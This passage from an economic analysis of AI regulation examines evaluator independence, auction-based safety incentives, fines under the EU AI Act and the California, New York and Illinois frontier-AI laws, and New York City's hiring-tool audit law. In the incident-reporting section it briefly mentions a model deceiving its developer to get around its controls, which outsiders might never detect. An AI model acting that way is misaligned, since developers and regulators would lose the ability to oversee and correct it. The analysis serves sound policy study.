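Two of the Gujarat reforms would transfer to AI without much trouble. A regulator could pay evaluators from a levy on developers, and it could have someone else repeat part of each evaluation. Repeat tests suit benchmarks well, because a second team can run the same tasks on the same version of the model. They suit red-teaming less well, because a team that misses a flaw may have been unlucky rather than careless, so a penalty for each missed flaw would partly punish bad luck.

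Random assignment is harder for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could all measure smoke. Few organisations can test an advanced AI model for dangerous capabilities, and they have different specialities. Until the field grows, a regulator might have to choose between a random auditor and a competent one. Paying a reliable fee from a central fund could help it grow.

Two cases from 2025 show that evaluators can depend on developers for more than payment. In January 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, and had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch had agreed not to disclose this sooner. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, doesn't accept payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has taken free access and computing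 credits. But METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR said this condition applied to none of its other published reports.

Publicly funded inspectors do not depend on fees. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which belongs to a government department, reported in December 2025 on two years of tests covering more than 30 advanced models. But it relied on developers for access to unreleased systems, so a developer that disliked its findings could have made the next evaluation harder. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that graded eight leading companies' safety practices in the same month, needed less cooperation but had to work largely from outside the companies.

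These are examples rather than a survey, and none of them shows that an evaluator falsified a result. Nobody has yet repeated AI evaluations on a large scale to find out how often the original evaluators were too lenient, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The experiment supports separating an auditor's income from the firm it audits. For AI, the same argument extends to access, since an auditor who needs the developer's permission to return has a reason to be agreeable. A regulator would therefore have to guarantee access as well as fees. (Statutory audit duties differ in how far they do either.)

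### An auction for safer models

A regulator can also reward firms that do more than the standard requires. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) compares a fixed safety threshold with a contest between firms. Under the fixed threshold, each firm spends exactly enough to pass, and a firm whose system earns less than that amount stays out of the market.

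In the contest, the regulator still rejects every model below the threshold. It then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the firm with the safer model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or a faster review. Economists call this an all-pay auction because every firm pays its bid, the amount it spends on making its model safe, whether or not it wins.

Firms value the premium differently, and each knows only its own value and how other firms' values are distributed. If a firm values the premium at v, its best bid is

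b = c + v · F(v) − ∫ F(z) dz, taken from 0 to v,

where c is the cost of just meeting the threshold and F(v) is the share of competing firms that value the premium at less than v. Because firms that value the premium more also bid more, F(v) is the firm's chance of winning. Its bid is the cost of the threshold plus the expected value of the premium, minus a margin that it keeps as profit.

Suppose that meeting the threshold costs 4.6 million dollars in the AI firm's industry and that the premium's value to firms is spread evenly between zero and 10 million. The formula becomes b = 4.6 + v²/20. A firm that doesn't care about the premium spends 4.6 million, one that values it at 5 million spends 5.85 million and one that values it at 10 million spends 9.6 million. Participation also rises, because firms expect to gain from the contest. A firm that values the premium at 3 million expects to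 gain 0.45 million, so it enters if its system earns at least 4.15 million instead of 4.6 million.

The additional spending is useful only if the threshold is too low.

| Cost of meeting the threshold (million dollars) | Average testing plus expected harm, fixed threshold (million dollars) | Average testing plus expected harm, contest (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.4 | 7.7 |
| 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

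At the first-best threshold of 4.6 million, the contest makes firms test more than is worthwhile. Bornstein and colleagues argue that AI capabilities grow so fast that today's threshold may soon be too low. A contest could then keep firms ahead of a standard that the regulator is slow to update.

In calculations from the model's own equations, with firms' values drawn from either an even or a bell-shaped distribution, the contest raises participation by up to 15 per cent and compliance by about 20 per cent over a fixed threshold. The 20 per cent is an increase in what participating firms spend, not in how safe their models are. In the running example, spending 20 per cent more than 4.6 million dollars would lower the probability of harm from 1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. The gain in participation disappears when the threshold is very cheap or very expensive to meet, because then nearly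 every firm enters or nearly every firm stays out.

The model assumes that a single score measures safety, that more spending always raises the score and that the regulator's test data resemble the firm's. Bornstein and colleagues checked the assumption about spending with an image classifier that identifies gender from photographs of faces. As they raised an under-represented racial group's share of the training images from 5 to 50 per cent, the gap in error rates between groups fell at each step, from 22.6 to 9.4. This shows that one kind of spending improves one measure of fairness in one fairly small model, but not that a developer's spending would improve protection against dangerous capabilities as predictably.

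A prize for the highest score also gives firms more reason to tune their models to the test. In the contest, every additional point improves a firm's chance of winning, whereas a firm that has passed a fixed threshold gains nothing from further tuning. If tuning raises the score with less effort than real safety work does, firms will compete by tuning.

The pairing adds luck, since the two safest models may be paired with each other, and one of them then wins nothing. Bornstein and colleagues suggest either repeating the draw many times or giving each firm a share of the premium that matches its rank, so that the median firm receives half.

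Like refusing approval, the contest works on firms that couldn't pay a fine. But the regulator must score every model accurately enough to rank it. For 1,000 releases, that takes 1,000 evaluations, compared with 100 for random inspections backed by a $46 million fine. The contest also needs a premium worth competing for. If the premium is a faster review, evaluators will have to review the winners' models before everyone else's.

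## Penalties in current law, measured against the model

A fine of one million dollars cannot make a firm spend two million on testing, unless the firm has some other reason to test. The minimum-fine formula, rearranged, turns this into a rule of thumb. With no other incentive, a fine can induce at most as much evaluation spending as the fine multiplied by the probability that the regulator finds a shortfall:

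e ≤ P · A,

where A is the fine and P is the probability that a firm with a shortfall ends up paying it. An inspector has to visit, notice the problem and persuade the authorities to act. If inspectors visit one firm in ten, catch 80 per cent of shortfalls and see half of those lead to a fine, P is 4 per cent.

Actual spending may be well below this limit, because statutes set maximum fines and regulators often charge less, as the Coast Guard did with oil spills. False accusations weaken the incentive further, but a smaller fine may be enough for a firm that has commercial reasons to test.

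### What four laws penalise

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to the evaluation requirement in the model. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules deliberately or negligently. The same maximum applies if the provider gives the Commission misleading information or refuses it access to the model. The duties began in August 2025 and the power to fine a year later.

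California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to share their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025) lists four violations that can cost a large developer up to 1 million dollars each:

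- failing to publish or transmit a required document;
- making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- failing to report a safety incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, penalises the same four violations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) sets a maximum of 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for each later one. Illinois's SB 315 has the same two maximums and adds a fifth violation, failing to hire an independent auditor.

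The state laws concern a narrow set of dangers. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a system without meaningful human oversight, or a system escaping control. The penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. New York uses the same thresholds.

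| Law | Penalty for harm itself | Penalty for a missing evaluation | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Yes, when answering the Commission |
| California SB 53 | No | Only if it breaks the developer's own framework | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | No | Only if it breaks the developer's own framework | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Only if it breaks the developer's own framework, but also for a missing audit | Yes |

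None of the four laws contains Cohen's penalty for harm. They rely on act-based penalties, and in the three state laws most of these apply to what a developer publishes and reports.

### What the ceilings could induce

The next table applies the rule of thumb to the highest fine for one violation, assuming that every inspection finds the shortfall and leads to the full fine. The last column gives the chance of inspection that would make the AI firm spend 4.6 million on evaluation if it had no other reason to test. Amounts are in millions, in euros for the EU and dollars for the states, and the comparison with 4.6 million ignores the exchange rate.

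| Law | Highest fine | 1% inspected | 10% inspected | 50% inspected | Chance needed for 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, turnover up to 500 million | 15 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 31% |
| EU, turnover of 10 billion | 300 | 3 | 30 | 150 | 1.5% |
| California | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | none is enough |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | none is enough |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | 3 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 1.5 | none is enough |

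The European fine increases with the firm's size, so the Commission could deter the largest providers with rare inspections if it were willing to charge close to the maximum. The state fines are too small for that. Even if a state caught every shortfall, the AI firm would pay a $1 million fine for a first violation that saved it $4.6 million.

Both California and New York considered much higher fines. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut its maximum from 10 million dollars. New York's original Act allowed 10 million for a first violation and 30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law*, and it also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature replaced the Act before it took effect. At a 50 per cent chance of inspection, the original fine for a first violation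 could have induced 5 million dollars of evaluation, just enough for the AI firm, while the current fine could induce half a million.

SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 per cent, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with 100 million dollars of computing power, the first penalty would have been at most 10 million. A penalty of that size, collected only after a traced harm, would have led to no testing in the running example, where a harm penalty has no effect until it exceeds 40 million.

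A prosecutor might raise the total by counting several violations. A developer that skips its tests may break its own framework, publish an incomplete transparency report and make a false statement about both. At a 10 per cent chance of inspection, the developer will spend 4.6 million dollars only if the penalties it risks total at least 46 million. At the maximum penalty, that would take 46 violations in California, or 16 in New York or Illinois. The penalty sections don't define how to count violations, so the courts will have to decide whether such a total is possible.

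The fines are better suited to making developers publish things. Anyone can see that a report is missing from a website, so P is close to 1, and a $1 million fine can induce up to $1 million of work on the document. P should also be high for the Illinois audit requirement, which starts in 2028. A developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, so the state would soon notice a missing audit. The fine is enough if an audit costs less than $1 million, or less than $3 million if the developer has a previous violation.

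The audit should also make hidden shortfalls easier to find. If auditors catch 80 per cent of broken promises and the attorney general always wins the maximum fine, the expected fine is 0.8 million dollars for a first violation and 2.4 million for a later one. A firm that loses 1.6 million by testing properly, as the AI firm does when its commercial earnings are counted, would comply only after its first conviction. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although the law forbids payment that depends on the result.

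A firm may avoid reporting an incident because the report can lead to lawsuits. New York requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422*), and California allows 15 days. Suppose a report would cost the firm 200 million dollars in damages and silence leaves a 50 per cent chance of discovery. If discovery brings the same damages plus a 1 million dollar fine, silence costs about 100 million on average, so the firm stays silent. The fine would have to reach 200 million to change that. Many disasters on the scale these laws describe would be hard to hide, but the definition of an incident also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, and outsiders might never discover that.

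### Standards that developers write for themselves

In the model, the regulator chooses the required effort, e*. The state laws leave most of that choice to the developer. The New York State Senate's *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) lists what a developer's framework must describe, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside evaluators and the security of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It doesn't require any particular test or amount of testing, but the law penalises a developer that fails to follow its own framework.

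If the AI firm's framework promises exactly the 1.4 million dollars of testing it would do anyway for commercial reasons, the firm will keep its promise without any threat of a fine. Promising 4.6 million dollars' worth would bring it only the risk of a penalty for falling short. A developer that has promised too much can also amend its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The penalty for breaking a framework thus gives developers a reason to promise less, much as a duty to repair known flaws gives them a reason not to look for any.

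Publication partly counteracts this, because customers, employees and journalists can compare frameworks and ask why one has become weaker. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also allows the New York office that administers the Act to consider further reporting and publication requirements, but it does not mention minimum tests.

The ban on false statements has a similar gap. New York and Illinois both exempt a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested carelessly but honestly believed its system was safe might avoid a penalty, so the ban deters lying about tests more than it deters poor testing.

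The Illinois law requires a developer's framework to address outside standards and industry best practices. If a standards body published a detailed evaluation protocol, developers that adopted it would commit to a level of effort set by someone else. The fines alone would still be too small to enforce an expensive protocol.

### Fines that rise with repeat violations

New York and Illinois triple the maximum fine after a first violation. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) studies a more developed system of escalating penalties, the United States Environmental Protection Agency's enforcement of air pollution rules. The agency can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator", which brings closer scrutiny and larger fines.

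Blundell and colleagues estimated a model in which plants decide when to invest in pollution-reducing equipment, taking into account how the agency will treat them later. They found that fines, investment and the designation were all costly to most plants. In their simulations, ending this escalation while keeping total fines the same would raise the damage from pollution by 164 per cent. The figure depends on the estimated model because the agency never tried the alternative policy.

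Escalating penalties let a regulator be lenient with plants that had bad luck and still threaten those that keep breaking the rules. The same applies to inspections of AI evaluations. With the error-prone inspections described earlier, a firm without proper testing is 8 times as likely as a compliant one to fail a single inspection, and 64 times as likely to fail two in a row. A heavy fine for a second failure therefore falls on few compliant firms.

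But a higher fine for the next violation does little to prevent the first one. At worst, it makes the AI firm test properly from then on, which costs no more per release than testing properly from the start. Only the first fine deters the first violation. At a 10 per cent chance of inspection, a firm that never tests gets through ten releases, on average, by the time it is caught. It has saved 46 million dollars and owes a fine of 1 million. If the next fine is 3 million dollars, the expected cost of not testing is 0.3 million per release. The firm saves 4.6 million per release by not testing, so it still doesn't test.

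The pollution agency's designation is more powerful because its consequences for a plant go beyond the next fine. New York and Illinois raise only the maximum fine after a first violation, and their penalty sections do not provide for more frequent inspections of a developer with a violation on its record. They also set no date after which a first violation stops counting, so a careful developer that an auditor once wrongly accused would face the higher maximum indefinitely. A regulator could copy the pollution agency's approach by examining every release from a developer with a recent violation, at the developer's expense, until the developer had passed several times.

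### When detection matters more than the fine

A 2026 calculation for India finds that a law can have large enough fines and still fail for lack of detection. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees for failing to safeguard personal data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares this with an assumed compliance cost of 100 million rupees a year and an assumed reputational loss of 1 billion. A company complies if

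k < ρ · (F + L),

where k is the cost of compliance, F the fine, L the reputational loss and ρ the probability that a breach occurs and that the authorities detect and punish it. The company complies once ρ exceeds 100 / 3,500, or about 2.9 per cent. Since the fine is already large compared with the cost of compliance, the book concludes that detection is the binding constraint and that an under-resourced enforcement board would produce non-compliance even under a well-drafted law.

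The threshold is harder to meet than it looks, because ρ includes the chance of a breach. If one careless company in ten has a breach each year, the board must detect and punish 29 per cent of breaches. If only 3 per cent have one, the board must punish nearly all of them. The formula also assumes that compliance removes the risk. If compliance only halves the risk, the threshold doubles to 5.7 per cent. All the inputs except the maximum fine are illustrative, so the calculation shows how the incentives work but does not measure how Indian companies behave.

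The book also calculates how likely audits are to find a defect. An auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 safeguards, and spots a defect in a checked safeguard 80 per cent of the time, has a 32 per cent chance of finding a given defect in one audit and a 69 per cent chance over three yearly audits. Better tests and a focus on the riskiest safeguards raise that probability without more auditors. A company that neglects a safeguard for three years also saves three years of costs, so the three-year probability should be compared with that larger saving.

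The conclusion is the opposite for the American state laws. Their fines alone cannot make an AI firm test properly, however many inspectors the states employ. In the European Union, the conclusion depends on the provider's size and on how much of the maximum fine the Commission is willing to impose.

The states also have ways to detect violations without inspections. California and Illinois protect employees who report dangers or violations, and Illinois requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel. Someone on the testing team knows whether the tests took place, which an outside inspector may struggle to establish. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so their agencies need not compete with other programmes for that money.

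### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record of any law that requires firms to evaluate algorithms. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a ban on employers using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use such a tool. They face penalties for a missing audit or notice, whether or not the tool discriminates.

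A first violation costs up to 500 dollars and each later one between 500 and 1,500 dollars. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe as much as 546,500 dollars, before any fines for missing notices. If an audit cost 50,000 dollars (an invented figure), a chance of just over 9 per cent of paying that total would be enough to make the employer buy one. If the city charged only for the day on which it discovered the violation, even certain discovery would not be enough.

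Few employers seem to have complied. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement helps explain why employers had little to fear. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and received only two about these tools in the law's first two years. When auditors placed test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

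These findings suggest a very small P. If 1,000 employers were breaking the law, two complaints in two years would give each about a 0.1 per cent chance per year of drawing a complaint, and an expected fine of at most about 550 dollars. Even if the department had reviewed every employer, it would have caught roughly one violation in 17, assuming all the potential cases were real. The rule of thumb predicts that few employers would pay for an audit on those terms.

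But the rule cannot explain every missing audit, because some employers may not have been breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say and that the law therefore doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues conclude that a missing audit is not proof of a violation. In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and reported that, after industry lobbying, the definition of a covered tool had become so narrow that most companies considered their tools exempt.

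The model assumes that a firm knows the rule applies to it and then chooses its effort. When a firm can place itself outside the rule at a cost of x, the limit on what the fine can induce becomes

e ≤ the smaller of P · A and x.

If adding a brief human review for 10,000 dollars exempts an employer from the law, no fine will make it spend more than that on an audit. Higher fines would make adding the review more attractive. The laws on frontier models are harder to avoid because a developer's revenue and computing power are easier to measure than a recruiter's influence. New York and Illinois also count the computing power used for later modifications of a model, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting up its training.

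Employers' freedom to decide whether the law covers them may also distort the results they publish. Wright and colleagues found selection-rate ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators often suspect discrimination, in nearly all the posted audits. An employer with a worse result could stop using the tool, or conclude that the law did not apply and publish nothing. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about the hiring tools in use across the city.

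The audits are also weak in content because, as Gupta points out, the law requires little more than the percentage of candidates the software selects from each race and sex category, without accounting for differences such as education. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio of 0.75 might reflect bias or a difference in the applicants' qualifications. Gupta suggests using tests that measure the strength of the statistical evidence, and having the regulator base its decision on that strength. Fines for failing to audit could then lead to more useful audits, although the law doesn't stop employers from continuing to use a tool that does badly.

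### Reputation, market access and lawsuits

Defenders of small fines can reply that firms have more to lose than the fine. The largest developers already had an incentive to publish something. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* notes in its findings that major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, though not all provided consistent information. A law that only has to bring the others up to that level may not need a large fine.

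Reputation can be added to the rule of thumb in the same way as in the Indian calculation. With a fine of 1 million dollars, the AI firm will spend 4.6 million on evaluation if its loss of business after being caught, L, satisfies

P · (1 + L) ≥ 4.6.

If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, L must be at least 45 million dollars. That is 9 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that only just meets the 500 million dollar threshold, but less than half a per cent for one with revenue of 10 billion. If the chance is 1 per cent, L must be at least 459 million.

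A very large developer could plausibly lose that much after a scandal, but such losses seem less likely after a finding that it left out some tests and nobody was hurt. Reputational losses also depend on the same P as the fine, because a developer loses no customers over a shortfall that nobody discovers. They therefore make detection more valuable but can't substitute for it.

Losing access to a market can be a much larger threat than a fine. The AI Act allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the AI firm expected to earn 50 million from selling its system in Europe, a 10 per cent chance of losing all of it would be an expected loss of 5 million, enough by itself to induce the firm to spend the required 4.6 million on evaluation. The threat works only if the firm believes the Commission would remove a popular model because its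 evaluation was inadequate.

New York also makes market access conditional. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, but it includes no test results, so it gives the regulator no information about evaluation. A developer that fails to file one owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is more than enough for a form that costs little to complete. Illinois has a similar rule.

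Private lawsuits provide the harm-based penalty that the statutes leave out. The New York and Illinois laws create no new right to sue over violations, but they preserve existing rights (for New York, see Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, 2026), so people injured by an AI system can still sue under ordinary liability law. European Union members had until 9 December 2026 to implement a directive that extends strict product liability to software, including AI systems.

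In the running example, suppose that victims can recover the full 200 million dollars whenever investigators trace the harm, which happens half the time. The firm then spends 3.2 million dollars on testing without any regulation. Raising that to 4.6 million would cost it about 0.4 million more than it would save in expected damages. A fine of 1 million dollars for stopping short of 4.6 million would offset that extra cost if the regulator detected 39 per cent of shortfalls, but at 10 per cent the fine would have to be about 3.9 million. A small fine can therefore be enough if liability already leads the firm to do most of the testing.

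The state laws may strengthen such lawsuits by producing evidence. A victim who must prove negligence could use the developer's published framework and audit report to argue that the developer fell short of its own standard. A developer's lawyers would expect this and might advise it to promise less. New York's Act preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm, so tracing the harm to the developer would remain difficult when a user has modified or misused the system.

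Lawsuits provide the weakest incentive to prevent the disasters that the state laws define, because those disasters could cost more than even a large developer can pay. If a developer has good reason to fear ordinary claims, a $1 million fine may usefully add to its incentive to look for ordinary faults. But the fine adds almost no incentive to run an expensive test for a rare catastrophe, and ordinary claims give the developer little reason to run one either.
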